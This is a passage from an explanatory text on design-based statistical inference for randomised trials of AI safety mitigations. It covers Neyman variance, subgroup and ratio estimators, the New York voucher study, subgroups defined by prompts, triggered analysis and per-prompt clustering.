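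Suppose that, given the users' probabilities, the results of different users are independent draws and the draws do not depend on the assignment. The difference in means is then unbiased for the effect on expected outcomes, and it varies for two reasons:

- The assignment determines whose probabilities count in each arm. By Neyman's formula, this contributes P₁²/n₁ + P₀²/n₀ − Pτ²/N, where P₁², P₀² and Pτ² are the variances across users of pᵢ(1), of pᵢ(0) and of the difference between them.
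- Each user's result is then like the toss of a weighted coin, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Write Q₁ for the average of this quantity over all N users with the mitigation, and Q₀ for the average without it. Because the tosses are independent, they contribute Q₁/n₁ + Q₀/n₀.

The true variance is therefore

(P₁² + Q₁)/n₁ + (P₀² + Q₀)/n₀ − Pτ²/N.

The observed outcomes in the treated arm also vary for both reasons, so s₁² averages P₁² + Q₁, and likewise s₀² averages P₀² + Q₀. The Neyman variance estimate exceeds the true variance by Pτ²/N on average, so it remains conservative. The same proof works for outcomes other than yes or no, with the variance of each user's random outcome in place of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

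The excess can now be zero even when the average effect is −4 points. If the classifier lowers everyone's probability from 8% to 4%, the effect on expected outcomes is the same for all users, so Pτ² is zero and the Neyman estimate is unbiased. The refinement that narrowed the interval to ±0.19 points would cut the coverage for the effect on expected outcomes to about 93% here, which is another reason to prefer Neyman's simpler version.

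A trial with the assistant's "temperature" set to zero would be less random, but it would estimate the effect of the classifier on an assistant that nobody uses. Temperature controls how freely the assistant departs from the likeliest next word. Miller advises against lowering it for benchmarks because that changes the model's behaviour. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from one third to 1. It gets 67% right at the normal temperature and 75% at zero.

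The proof assumes independence between users, which can fail. Suppose a server fault disables half of the classifier's rules in some weeks, so that the effect is −6 points in good weeks and −2 in bad ones, and the two are equally common. The effect averaged over weeks is −4. A one-week trial will produce an estimate close to −6 or −2, with a narrow interval that almost certainly misses −4, and ten times as many users would only make the interval narrower. Yang (2025), in *Design-Based Inference under Random Potential Outcomes*, points out that adding units cannot average away a shock they all share. He proves that a single experiment can recover the expected effect if, roughly, each unit's outcome depends on those of only a few others. To average over shocks that hit everyone, the company has to run the trial for several weeks, and the number of weeks matters more for this than the number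 of users.

### From the trial to the launch

Even a launch limited to the same 200,000 users goes beyond what the trial tested. Complete randomisation gave the classifier to exactly half of them, so the trial could never have assigned it to all of them. Aronow and colleagues show that a comparison between arms can keep a causal meaning for the assignments that the design allows, but conclusions about other assignments need the full assumptions of no interference and a single version of the treatment. These assumptions can fail if, for instance, human reviewers can just keep up with the doubtful cases from 100,000 users and fall behind when the number doubles.

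The mix of users can change as new ones join. Suppose the classifier has no effect on minors, who were 5% of the trial, and an effect of −4.2 points on everyone else. If the company then signs contracts with schools and minors become 20% of its users, the average effect shrinks to about −3.4 points, well outside the interval, although nothing was wrong with the trial. Schochet describes the usual remedy, which is to reweight the trial's users so that their recorded characteristics match those of the target population. This works if the records include every characteristic that differs between the two populations and alters the effect. A company that records age but not language could correct for the larger share of minors, but not for the change in languages that a launch in Ethiopia would bring.

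The classifier's effect on people who try to get round safeguards is harder to predict, because they react to the launch itself. During the trial, the classifier ran on about half of their accounts for one week, and someone with several accounts could switch to one without it. After the launch it runs on every account, so they have more reason to look for a weakness, and they have far more time to find one. Once somebody posts a method that works, the classifier's effect may shrink within days. It could also grow, if casual troublemakers give up. The randomised trial can't measure either change, and reweighting its sample doesn't help, because the same people will behave differently after the launch. The company needs other evidence, such as attacks by hired testers who know how the classifier works. It could also leave the classifier off for a small random group after the launch and keep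 comparing, but those users would be unprotected.

Finally, the company may replace the model. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats the distribution of a model's output as depending on the model, the prompt, the settings for choosing words, and the inputs. A new model therefore gives every user new values of both pᵢ(1) and pᵢ(0), even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose only 1% of users would receive a bad response from the new model without the classifier, compared with 8% before. An effect of −4 points is then impossible. The effect will be −0.5 points if the classifier still halves the rate, but it could be close to zero if the new model has learned to avoid the responses that the classifier used to catch. The old trial's results are consistent with both possibilities, so the company would have to run the classifier on the new model's responses, or repeat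 the trial, to tell which is true.

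## How is the effect in a pre-specified subgroup estimated?

Before the draw in the invented trial, the company named two groups of special concern: 10,000 known minors and 300 users with earlier explicit signs of suicidal planning. To estimate the classifier's effect on the minors, we can compare the treated minors with the control minors and calculate the interval by applying Neyman's formula to the minors alone. This method is valid, but the proof needs one more step because the company fixed the size of each arm and left the number of minors in each arm to chance. Schochet (2024), in *Design-based RCT estimators and central limit theorems*, supplies that step without assuming a larger population.

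### The effect and who counts

Suppose a subgroup has G members. Its subgroup effect is the average of the members' individual effects:

subgroup effect = (1/G) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)], adding up over the members only.

For the minors, this is a fixed number that describes these 10,000 users and nobody else.

The theory covers baseline subgroups, whose membership the mitigation cannot change. Users who complained about a blocked reply during the trial are not such a group, because the classifier causes some of the complaints. The mitigation could also affect who is listed as a minor if the company kept updating its list during the week. If some teenagers revealed their age while appealing against a block, the list would gain minors from the treated arm but not from the control arm. The company therefore has to freeze the list before the draw.

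Schochet analyses one characteristic at a time, and each user belongs to exactly one category of that characteristic. Age divides the users into known minors and everyone else, and earlier signs of suicidal planning divide them into the 300 who had shown such signs and everyone else. The 15 known minors among the 300 count once in each analysis.

A company that searches for its subgroups instead of naming them in advance can follow Huang and colleagues, who split the sample at random, find the subgroups in one part and estimate the effects in the other. Nobody in the second part influenced the choice of subgroups, so for those users the subgroups are in effect pre-specified. However, the estimates use a smaller sample.

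### Why the estimate is a ratio

Write g₁ for the number of subgroup members in the treated arm and g₀ for the number in the control arm. The estimate is

(total outcomes of treated members)/g₁ − (total outcomes of control members)/g₀.

The denominators are always 100,000 for the whole trial, but in a subgroup they vary with the random assignment. About 95% of assignments put between 4,905 and 5,095 of the minors in the treated arm, and between 133 and 167 of the 300 at-risk users. Chance therefore affects both the numerator and the denominator of each fraction, so the subgroup estimator is a ratio estimator.

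Always dividing by the expected number of minors per arm, 5,000, would keep the denominators fixed, but it could produce an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose every minor sends at least one message during the week, whichever arm they are in, and 5,095 minors land in the treated arm and 4,905 in the control arm. Dividing by 5,000 gives "rates" of 101.9% and 98.1%, so the classifier would seem to have an effect of 3.8 percentage points. Dividing by the actual numbers gives 100% in both arms.

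Many ratio estimators are slightly biased, but this one isn't. Among the draws that put exactly g₁ members in the treated arm, every member has the same chance of treatment, g₁/G. On average, member *i* therefore contributes

(g₁/G) × Yᵢ(1)/g₁ = Yᵢ(1)/G

to the treated mean. The random g₁ has cancelled out, and the same happens in the control arm. The estimate is unbiased for each split of the subgroup between the arms, so it is also unbiased over all splits together.

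The argument excludes random assignments that put no subgroup members in one arm, because they give no estimate. Such assignments are very rare except in tiny subgroups. In a trial of 40 people with a subgroup of 12, Schochet calculates that both arms will contain at least one subgroup member with probability 0.9999.

With users 1, 3 and 4 as the subgroup, the six-user trial from earlier shows the cancellation. The mitigation prevents a harmful response for user 1. User 3 gets one with or without it, and user 4 gets one in neither case, so the subgroup effect is −1/3.

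| Treated members | Control members | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | −1.0 |
| 3, 4 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1, 4 | 3 | −1.0 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | +0.5 |

Each row arises from three of the 20 possible assignments. The remaining two assignments put all three members in the same arm. The estimates average −1/3 both when one member gets the mitigation and when two do.

### Actual or expected sizes

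Once g₁ and g₀ are known, the treated members are a simple random sample of the subgroup. Neyman's formula then applies with the subgroup's own numbers:

S₁²/g₁ + S₀²/g₀ − Sτ²/G,

where the three variances now run over the G members. This is the conditional variance. It describes only those draws that split the subgroup as the company's own draw did.

The unconditional variance is taken over all possible draws. It is the average of the conditional variances plus a term for how much the average estimate varies between splits. The second term is zero here because the estimate averages to the true effect under every split. The unconditional variance is therefore the conditional formula with 1/g₁ and 1/g₀ replaced by their averages over all splits.

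Those averages are slightly larger than one divided by the expected size. If an arm were equally likely to get 100 or 200 members, for example, the average of 1/100 and 1/200 would be 0.0075, but 1/150 is only 0.0067. An unlucky split costs more precision than a lucky one gains. In large subgroups the gap becomes negligible, so Schochet's large-sample formula uses the expected sizes. With p for the share of all users who get the mitigation, it is

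S₁²/(pG) + S₀²/((1 − p)G) − Sτ²/G.

He also derives a factor slightly below 1 (0.997 for the 300 at-risk users) but omits it from most of his calculations. For the three-member subgroup above, the formula with expected sizes gives a variance of 0.333 instead of the true 0.389, a serious error. For the 300 at-risk users, the average of 1/g₁ is only about 0.3% larger than 1/150, and for the minors the difference is about 0.01%.

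Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to condition on quantities like g₁. Schochet describes a conditional analysis as measuring what "did" occur and an unconditional one as capturing what "could" occur. He bases his theory on the unconditional version because a trial like the company's randomises the whole sample without fixing the number of minors in each arm. But he concludes that analysts may prefer the conditional version in practice, because it is simpler and works just like the analysis of the full trial.

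There are two more reasons to condition on the split. The split is random and gives no information about whether the classifier works. And an interval with 95% coverage for every possible split also has 95% coverage overall, so the company loses nothing by conditioning.

The choice between actual and expected subgroup sizes rarely makes much difference to the standard error. Suppose the draw had put 167 of the 300 at-risk users in the treated arm and 133 in the control arm, which is about as uneven a split as usually occurs. With bad-response rates of 4% and 8% in those arms, the standard error would be 2.81 points using the actual sizes and 2.74 using the expected ones. Schochet explains that the chance of a badly uneven split falls exponentially as the arms grow. Even in his example of a trial with 100 people, half of them in the subgroup, a split that differs from the expected sizes by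 a fifth changes the standard error by at most 2.6%.

### The minors and the at-risk users

Suppose the draw splits both groups evenly. As in the full trial, the company cannot estimate Sτ², so it drops that term and replaces S₁² and S₀² with the observed variances. For the minors, these are about 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384 in the treated arm and 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736 in the control arm. Dividing each by 5,000, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.47 points.

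| Group | Bad responses, control arm | Bad responses, treated arm | Estimate (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8,000 of 100,000 | 4,000 of 100,000 | −4 | 0.11 | −4.2 to −3.8 |
| Known minors | 400 of 5,000 | 200 of 5,000 | −4 | 0.47 | −4.9 to −3.1 |
| At-risk users | 12 of 150 | 6 of 150 | −4 | 2.74 | −9.4 to +1.4 |

The result for minors is clear. The classifier reduced the share who received a policy-breaking response, probably by between three and five points.

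For the 300 at-risk users the estimate is the same, but it rests on a difference of six people. The interval includes no effect, a small harmful effect and an effect twice as large as the average. The lack of a statistically significant effect is therefore not evidence that the classifier failed at-risk users, and the estimate is too uncertain to assure a regulator that it protected them. With only 18 bad responses in total, the bell-curve approximation behind the interval is also doubtful, which is a general problem with small subgroups.

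### The central limit theorem and its main condition

Li and Ding's theorem, which justified the bell-curve approximation for the full trial, requires fixed denominators. It still applies once the company conditions on g₁ and g₀, but an unconditional result needs further argument.

Schochet's solution is to treat membership as a weight. In the invented trial, each minor gets a weight of 20, because minors are one user in 20, and everybody else gets a weight of zero. The method subtracts the mean that all 10,000 minors would have with the classifier from each treated user's outcome, multiplies the difference by the user's weight, and averages the results over the whole treated arm. The denominator is 100,000 under every assignment, so Li and Ding's theorem applies to this weighted average. The average equals the error in the treated minors' mean multiplied by g₁/5,000. As the trial grows,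 g₁/5,000 approaches 1, so the error follows the same bell curve. The control arm works the same way.

The theorem concerns a sequence of ever larger trials with complete randomisation. Most of its conditions carry over from the full trial: there is no interference between users, even those in different subgroups, the mitigation has only one version, and each arm keeps a substantial share of the users. Within each subgroup, the variances must converge to finite values, and no single member's outcome may dominate. The new condition is that the number of subgroups stays fixed and each subgroup keeps a substantial share of the users, so every subgroup grows with the trial.

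Schochet proves a more general version in which the analyst also adjusts for facts known before the trial, provided those facts meet similar conditions. Such adjustment may still be unwise in a small subgroup.

The most important condition here is that each subgroup must grow. The theorem applies to the minors if the trial expands from 200,000 users to 2 million and the number of minors rises from 10,000 to 100,000. It doesn't apply to the at-risk group if the trial adds 1.8 million users but that group stays at 300. The extra users would make the overall interval about a third as wide, but they wouldn't narrow the interval for the at-risk group. The theorem also doesn't cover a trial in which the company divides its users more finely as the trial grows, say by every combination of age, country and language. Whether 300 at-risk users are enough for this outcome doesn't depend on the size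 of the rest of the trial.

### Coin tosses, missing outcomes and regression software

The same methods work under Bernoulli randomisation, where the company assigns each user by a separate coin toss. Schochet treats this as first drawing the number of treated users at random, then choosing that many users completely at random. Unbiasedness and the central limit theorem carry over, and the conditional formula doesn't change. The number of treated minors varies slightly more than under complete randomisation, with a standard deviation of 50 instead of 49.

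Some outcomes may be missing, for instance because users delete conversations before the grader has scored them. To correct for this, Schochet weights each remaining user by one divided by the probability that a user with the same characteristics remains. If half the users in a category have deleted their conversations, those who remain count double. This method assumes that, among users with the same characteristics, deletion is unrelated to both the outcome and the arm. A classifier that annoyed people into deleting their accounts would violate this assumption. Schochet also treats the probabilities as known in the proof, although a company would usually have to estimate them.

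Most analysts will get their subgroup estimates from regression software. A regression with a separate baseline level and a separate effect for each subgroup gives exactly the differences in means described above. Schochet shows that his variance estimate agrees in large samples with the Huber-White or "robust" option, which allows outcomes to vary more in some groups than in others. When the regression contains nothing else, his standard error is usually a little larger in small subgroups, because it corrects for the number of subgroup members in each arm, while the Huber-White formula he examines corrects for the size of the whole trial. For the 300 at-risk users, the two standard errors are 2.73 and 2.74 points. With five members in each arm, his would be about 12% larger. Within the subgroup, the "HC2" option again reproduces Neyman's figure exactly.

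### Comparing one subgroup with another

In the invented trial, the estimated effect is −4 points for both minors and at-risk users, but only the estimate for minors is statistically significant. This doesn't show that the classifier works for one group and not for the other. To find out whether the effects differ, the company has to estimate the difference between them and calculate an interval for that difference.

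Subgroup effects are simple to compare when the subgroups have no members in common. Once the numbers of minors and adults in each arm are known, which minors are treated has no bearing on which adults are treated. The two estimates are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. Schochet proves that in large trials the estimates are also independent and jointly normal. With three or more subgroups, this result justifies the standard F-test or chi-square test of whether all the effects are equal.

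For the 190,000 users who are not known minors, the estimate is also −4 points, with a standard error of 0.11. The estimated difference in effect between minors and everyone else is zero, with an interval from about −0.95 to +0.95 points. So the trial found no sign that the classifier works less well for minors, though its effect on them could still be almost a point smaller. When the company compares the 300 at-risk users with everyone else, the interval extends 5.4 points on each side of zero, which is too wide to be useful.

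The minors and the at-risk users share 15 members, so the theorem doesn't cover a comparison between them. Because the overlap is small, the correlation between the two groups' estimates would be only about 0.01.

### How well it works in simulations

Schochet tested his intervals on simulated trials of 40, 100 and 200 people, each with two subgroups. He created five sets of potential outcomes, in which individual effects varied but averaged zero, and drew 10,000 random assignments for each set. The supplement to the preprint, Schochet (2023), *Design-Based RCT Estimators and Central Limit Theorems*, gives the full results. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals calculated without adjusting for other facts about the participants.

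| Subgroup members | People in the trial | Actual sizes | Expected sizes | Huber-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| 30 | 40 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| 25 | 100 | 95.3% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| 50 | 100 | 95.8% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| 75 | 100 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 200 | 95.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| 100 | 200 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 150 | 200 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.7% |

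Coverage is close to 95% everywhere, and usually slightly above it. It stayed between 95% and 96% when Schochet used skewed outcomes, and between 94.6% and 95.6% when he treated 40% or 60% of the participants instead of half. He multiplied the standard error by a number from the t-distribution instead of 1.96, which helps the smallest subgroups. For a subgroup of 20, that number is about 2.10.

These results are reassuring for outcomes like test scores, but they may not apply to the at-risk users. All the simulated outcomes were continuous, so almost every participant had a different value, and no simulation tested a rare yes-or-no outcome. The 300 at-risk users outnumber every subgroup in the table, but 282 of them have the same outcome, zero.

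The supplement also doesn't report coverage for any subgroup with fewer than 20 members. A subgroup of 10 appears only as the comparison group in the trials of 40 people, where Schochet tested whether the two effects were equal. With no true difference, the test should have given false positives in 5% of assignments, but it gave them in 5.7% to 6.7%, depending on the method.

### School vouchers in New York

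Schochet's real example is a trial of school vouchers. As in the invented example, the participants were volunteers, not a sample from a wider population. In 1997 a charitable programme in New York City held lotteries among low-income families with children in kindergarten to fourth grade. It offered 1,000 families up to $1,400 a year for three years towards a private school, and 960 of the losing families served as the control group. The researchers had planned in advance to report effects for African American and Latino pupils, each about 47% of the sample. They expected African American pupils to gain more because these pupils tended to live in poorer areas with weaker public schools.

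The lotteries took place within 30 blocks of similar families, and siblings always got the same result. Schochet therefore estimated the effects block by block and averaged siblings' scores. The outcome was a pupil's national percentile rank in reading and mathematics after one year. The table gives the estimated effect of being offered a voucher, with standard errors in brackets.

| Analysis | All pupils | African American | Latino |
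|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tested after a year | 0.25 (1.06) | 2.54 (1.45) | −0.86 (1.58) |
| Only pupils with a score from before the lottery | 0.88 (1.30) | 4.47 (1.73) | −1.11 (1.76) |
| The same pupils, adjusted for that earlier score | 1.70 (1.01) | 4.70 (1.27) | 0.50 (1.44) |

Schochet compared standard errors based on expected and actual subgroup sizes, and they were the same to two decimal places. He found a significant effect for African American pupils once he used earlier scores, and a significant difference between the subgroups (p = 0.028). However, most of the rise from 2.54 to 4.70 came from dropping pupils without an earlier score, including all the kindergartners, and very little came from the adjustment. About 78% of families offered a voucher used it. *Design-Based Estimation and Central Limit Theorems for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2024) extends the method to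 the effect on people who take up a treatment because they were offered it.

Schochet warns that the result for African American pupils depends on how the researchers defined race. He cites *Another Look at the New York City School Voucher Experiment* (Krueger and Zhu, 2002), which examined the original survey. The survey asked the parent to mark a single racial or ethnic category for the mother or female guardian, and the researchers gave the child the same category. A child with a Hispanic mother and a Black father therefore counted as Hispanic.

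Krueger and Zhu added children whose father was Black to the subgroup, which enlarged it by about 10%. In their most precise analysis, which included pupils without an earlier score, the first-year effect fell from 2.93 points to 2.19, and its 95% interval then barely included zero. The third-year effect fell from 2.19 to 1.52. The original researchers had reported a third-year effect of 5.5 points, so most of the drop from 5.5 to 1.52 came from the choice of pupils and adjustments rather than the definition of race.

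Peterson and Howell, two of the original researchers, disagreed in *Efficiency, Bias, and Classification Schemes* (2003). They pointed out that most of the children lived with their mothers, few of whom were married, so the mother's category was the sensible one. They also reported that 108 of their 120 estimates of the effect of attending a private school were positive and significant for African American pupils. Finally, they argued that including pupils without an earlier score risks bias, because nobody can check whether the arms started out equal. Design-based theory supports Krueger and Zhu on this last point, because whether a child had an earlier score was settled before the lottery. These pupils therefore form a baseline subgroup like any other, although pupils who missed the later tests could still cause bias.

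Children with a Black mother and children with at least one Black parent are both legitimate baseline subgroups, each with its own true effect and valid interval, so the theory doesn't determine which definition of race to use. The researchers had named "African American" pupils in advance, but people could still reasonably disagree about who belonged. An AI company that plans to report results for "minors" faces the same difficulty, because the users who give an age under 18 are not the same group as those an age-prediction system flags. The company needs to write down the exact rule, including the date and the version of any system that applies it, before it sees any outcomes.

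## What changes when the subgroup is a kind of prompt?

The company in the invented trial listed its known minors before the draw, so the classifier could not change who was on the list. Prompts are harder to list in advance. A company that wants to know the effect on "self-harm prompts" will usually search the conversations from the trial week, and by then the mitigation has influenced what people ask. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes chat logs in which some students reworded requests that ChatGPT had refused, while one replied with an insult and left. The reworded prompts exist only because of the refusal, and nobody knows what the student who left would have asked next.

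A subgroup effect is an average over members who each have two potential outcomes, one in each arm. If a person would send a prompt in only one arm, that prompt has only one potential outcome, so it has no effect to include in the average.

### A banner that seems to do harm

Suppose a company tests a banner with helpline numbers, which appears after a user's first message about self-harm. The banner does not affect how the assistant answers any given prompt. In each arm, 1,000 users send at least one self-harm prompt. Of these, 800 are worried people whose prompts draw a policy-breaking response 5% of the time. The other 200 are probing the safeguards, and their prompts draw one 30% of the time. Without the banner, everyone sends two self-harm prompts. With it, the worried people call a helpline after the first prompt instead of sending a second, and the others still send two.

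| Users in each arm | Prompts, control arm | Bad responses | Prompts, treated arm | Bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 worried people | 1,600 | 80 (5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| 200 people probing the safeguards | 400 | 120 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 1,200 | 160 (13.3%) |

The banner made no response worse, and the number of bad responses fell from 200 to 160. But the share of self-harm prompts with a bad response is 3.3 percentage points higher in the treated arm, which makes the banner seem to reduce safety. The share rose only because the banner removed low-risk prompts from the average. A larger trial would not correct this, because the interval would narrow around +3.3.

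Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, calls this kind of comparison an induced-distribution effect, because it measures each version of an assistant on the prompts that version leads people to write. A common-distribution effect compares both versions on the same prompts. In Li's example, an old and a new model both write usable routine emails 90% of the time, but the new model writes usable difficult emails 70% of the time and the old one 30%. The new model's excellent first drafts encourage people to bring it harder tasks, so its success rate over two rounds is 81%, compared with 87% for the old model, even though the new model is at least as good at every task.

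Random assignment still works, but Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that it identifies only the effect of assigning people to a kind of conversation, not the effect of the conversation that follows, which the person and the AI produce together. They imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both get a deliberately rude chatbot. The therapist soon steers the exchange towards civility, while the troll escalates it. In the banner trial, the company can report that bad responses fell from 0.20 to 0.16 per user among those who raised self-harm, but not that the assistant handled self-harm prompts any better or worse.

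The company can replay a fixed set of logged prompts with and without a mitigation to find out how it changes the handling of prompts. Every prompt then has both outcomes, but no real person reacts to the replies. Li proves that replay and a live test will favour the same model if its advantage on the common prompts is large enough. The required advantage grows with the shift in what people ask and with how unevenly the new model performs across prompts.

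### Subgroups that the mitigation cannot change

The simplest solution is to define the subgroup by conversations from before the trial. The company lists everyone who sent a self-harm prompt in the month before the draw and compares all their outcomes during the trial, whatever they talk about. The invented trial picked its 300 at-risk users this way, and the estimator for user subgroups applies unchanged. However, the list misses people who first raise the subject during the trial.

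The earlier conversations must also have taken place before any user encountered the mitigation. Companies often start a test on a few per cent of users and then expand it, keeping the first users in their original arms. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, describe a LinkedIn test in which the new version made people come back more often, which unbalanced the arms in the next stage. A list of at-risk users compiled between two stages could be unbalanced for the same reason. Randomly reassigning all users before the next stage would solve this, as would using a list compiled before the first stage.

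Analysts can also define subgroups by each user's first prompt in the trial. Users write this prompt before they encounter the mitigation, so those whose first prompt is about self-harm form a valid subgroup, provided the company has not announced the mitigation to the treated arm. But this gives only one prompt per user, and people may not open with their most sensitive question.

Assigning sessions instead of users provides more first prompts. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports tests that assigned each new conversation with a software agent to a variant, so one person could use several variants. A conversation kept its variant when the user returned to it. In a trial like this, the company can classify every session by its first prompt, which the user writes before seeing anything that depends on the session's arm. Later prompts count towards the session's outcome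 but must not affect its classification.

The drawback of randomising by session is that a user's sessions can influence each other. If the classifier blocks someone in one session, they may open another, and half the time the new session will be in the control arm. The comparison is still fair, but it applies to people who encounter the mitigation in about half of their sessions. After a launch, they would encounter it in every session and could not avoid it by opening a new one.

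### Users who would set off the classifier

Search engines and social networks had a related problem long before chatbots. A better weather forecast in the search results affects only people who search for the weather, and the data from everyone else add noise. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) mentions features that appear in less than 0.1% of traffic. The usual remedy is triggered analysis, which compares only users whom the feature could have affected. It is common enough to have its own textbook chapter, *Triggering for Improved Sensitivity*.

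In a classifier trial, the treated arm's logs show which users triggered the classifier. To find the control users who would have triggered it, the company runs the same classifier in the control arm and records the results, but lets every response through. Deng and Hu call this counterfactual logging.

The comparison is valid because a user's week goes the same way in both arms until the classifier first fires. The user's first message is the same in both arms, and so is the assistant's reply. The classifier checks the reply and does nothing if it finds nothing, so the user sees the same reply in either arm and sends the same second message. The same holds for each later message until the first alarm, which therefore comes at the same point in both arms or in neither. The assistant's replies are partly random, but this does not affect the argument because the randomness does not depend on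 the arm.

The company learns who belongs to this group only during the trial, but the assignment cannot change who belongs. The company can therefore analyse the group in exactly the same way as the minors. Suppose the classifier would fire for 10,000 users in each arm of the invented trial.

| Users in each arm | Bad responses, control arm | Bad responses, treated arm | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
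| 10,000 who set off the classifier | 6,000 | 2,000 | −40 |
| 90,000 who never do | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| All 100,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | −4 |

The effect among users who set off the classifier is −40 points, with a standard error of 0.63. These users are a tenth of the trial and the effect on everyone else is zero, so the overall effect is −4 points, with a standard error of 0.063. Comparing all users directly gave a standard error of 0.106. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that leaving out everyone else cuts the variance about twentyfold when the trigger rate is 5%. At the 10% rate here, the rule predicts a tenfold cut, but the variance falls only 2.8-fold. Most of the bad responses come from users who set off the classifier, so leaving out the others removes less noise.

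Users in both arms have the same experience only until their first alarm. After that, treated users have had a response blocked and control users have not, so the users who trigger a second alarm may differ between the arms. The company can study users whose first alarm was about self-harm, but not everyone who ever had a self-harm alarm, because an earlier block over weapons, for example, may already have changed the conversation.

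The company also has to choose which outcomes to count after the first alarm. Deng and Hu distinguish two kinds of triggered analysis: user-trigger analysis, which keeps all of a user's sessions from the first alarm onwards, and session-trigger analysis, which keeps only sessions with an alarm. Session-trigger analysis is often more precise, but it assumes that the feature has no effect on sessions without an alarm. That is risky for a classifier, since a user it blocks on Monday may try again on Tuesday with wording it doesn't detect.

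The silent classifier must have the same version and threshold as the live one. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) describes producing the other arm's output either live in the background or later from stored data. Running the classifier later on stored conversations would work too, but if the live classifier delays replies, treated users' experience differs slightly from the first message onward.

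If the company logged nothing in the control arm, it can divide the overall effect by the trigger rate in the treated arm. Here that gives −4/0.10, or −40 points again, but with a standard error of about 1.2. Deng and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by reweighting the control arm to resemble the treated users who never triggered the feature. The feature affected neither group, so any difference between the groups is noise, which they use to correct the main estimate. In one real experiment this cut the variance by a factor of 60. However, the reweighting has to make the two groups comparable, which random assignment alone does not guarantee.

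### When the mitigation changes who gets flagged

The argument fails for a safety instruction in the system prompt, because the instruction affects every reply, including the first. Suppose the company runs a self-harm detector silently in both arms. If the instruction makes the assistant sound warmer, some people may confide in it who would otherwise have kept quiet. The detector would then flag these people only in the treated arm. Comparing flagged users across the arms therefore mixes the effect of the instruction with a difference in who confided, and the company can't assume that the effect on unflagged users is zero. It has to identify the subgroup from earlier conversations or first prompts instead.

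Counting the flagged users in each arm is a useful check. If the mitigation does not affect who gets flagged and the arms are equal in size, the flagged users should split about evenly. Chen, Liu and Xu recommend a chi-squared test of the split. With 10,000 flagged users in the control arm and 9,600 in the treated arm, the p-value is about 0.004, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the company should not trust the comparison.

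This problem is common. About 10% of LinkedIn's triggered experiments used to have this bias, and Microsoft found a mismatch in group sizes in about 6% of its A/B tests. In one LinkedIn case, engineers tested job recommendations on members whom a separate model had classed as not actively looking for work. Better recommendations led members to click on more jobs, so the model reclassified some of them as active, and they dropped out of the treated arm. In another, the code stopped logging treated members once they had seen a promotion often enough, so the most active members were missing from the treated arm's data. A safety trial could be biased in the same way if its code stopped logging accounts that the classifier had blocked several times.

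An even split doesn't prove that the groups are comparable. If a system prompt leads 200 people to start talking about self-harm and 200 others to stop, the totals will match even though the prompt has changed who is in the group.

### When the labels are wrong

The detector that picked the 300 at-risk users before the draw makes mistakes, so the estimate is valid for the people it flagged and not necessarily for those at risk. Write q for the share of flagged users who really are at risk. Then

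effect in the flagged group = q × (effect on users at risk) + (1 − q) × (effect on false positives).

Suppose that 100 of the 300 flagged users in the invented trial were really at risk. The estimated effect of −4 points could result from an effect of −10 on those 100 and −1 on the other 200. It could also result from no effect on the 100 at risk and −6 on the rest. The two cases would lead to opposite decisions about the classifier, and adding more users of the same kind would not show which one is true.

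Human reviewers could read the conversations from before the trial, without knowing which arm each user was in, and decide who was really at risk. The users they select would form another baseline subgroup with its own valid estimate. Reading 300 people's conversations is feasible, but the subgroup would be even smaller.

False negatives are harder to find. People who hint at self-harm in slang or in a language the detector handles badly never enter the subgroup, so the estimate does not cover them. If the detector and the mitigation use similar models, they will probably miss the same people. The subgroup then contains mostly users for whom the mitigation works, and the estimate overstates the mitigation's benefit for people at risk as a whole.

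Labels from the trial period can also contain different errors in each arm. A detector that reads whole conversations has less text to use when the classifier has blocked half the replies. Treated users may also learn to use coded words, so that the detector no longer counts them in the subgroup.

### Users as clusters of prompts

In the invented trial, each user counted once, as either having received a bad response or not. Companies often report rates per prompt instead. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an assistant test that randomly assigned 2,674 users and calculated rates over all their turns. The share of responses that passed the user to a human on request fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. All of a user's prompts are in the same arm, so each user is a cluster.

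Schochet, Pashley and colleagues (2021), in *Design-Based Ratio Estimators and Central Limit Theorems for Clustered, Blocked RCTs*, developed an estimator for such trials. They had schools in mind, but it works the same way for users. Write Ȳⱼ for the share of user *j*'s prompts that received a bad response and wⱼ for the user's weight. The estimate is

(Σ wⱼȲⱼ / Σ wⱼ over treated users) − (Σ wⱼȲⱼ / Σ wⱼ over control users).

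Weighting each user by the number of prompts they sent counts every prompt equally, while giving each user a weight of 1 counts every user equally. The two averages can be very different. Suppose 99 users send 10 prompts each and never get a bad response, while one user sends 1,010 prompts and gets a bad response to half of them. The rate is 25% per prompt but 0.5% per user. Deng and Hu prefer averages per user because a few very heavy users can't dominate them.

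Weighting by prompt makes the denominators depend on which users land in each arm, so the estimator is a ratio estimator even for the whole trial. Unlike the estimator for user subgroups, it has a small bias, but Schochet and colleagues found the bias negligible in simulations. Their theory also treats the size of each cluster as fixed. That is reasonable for the number of pupils in a school, but a mitigation can change how many prompts a user sends.

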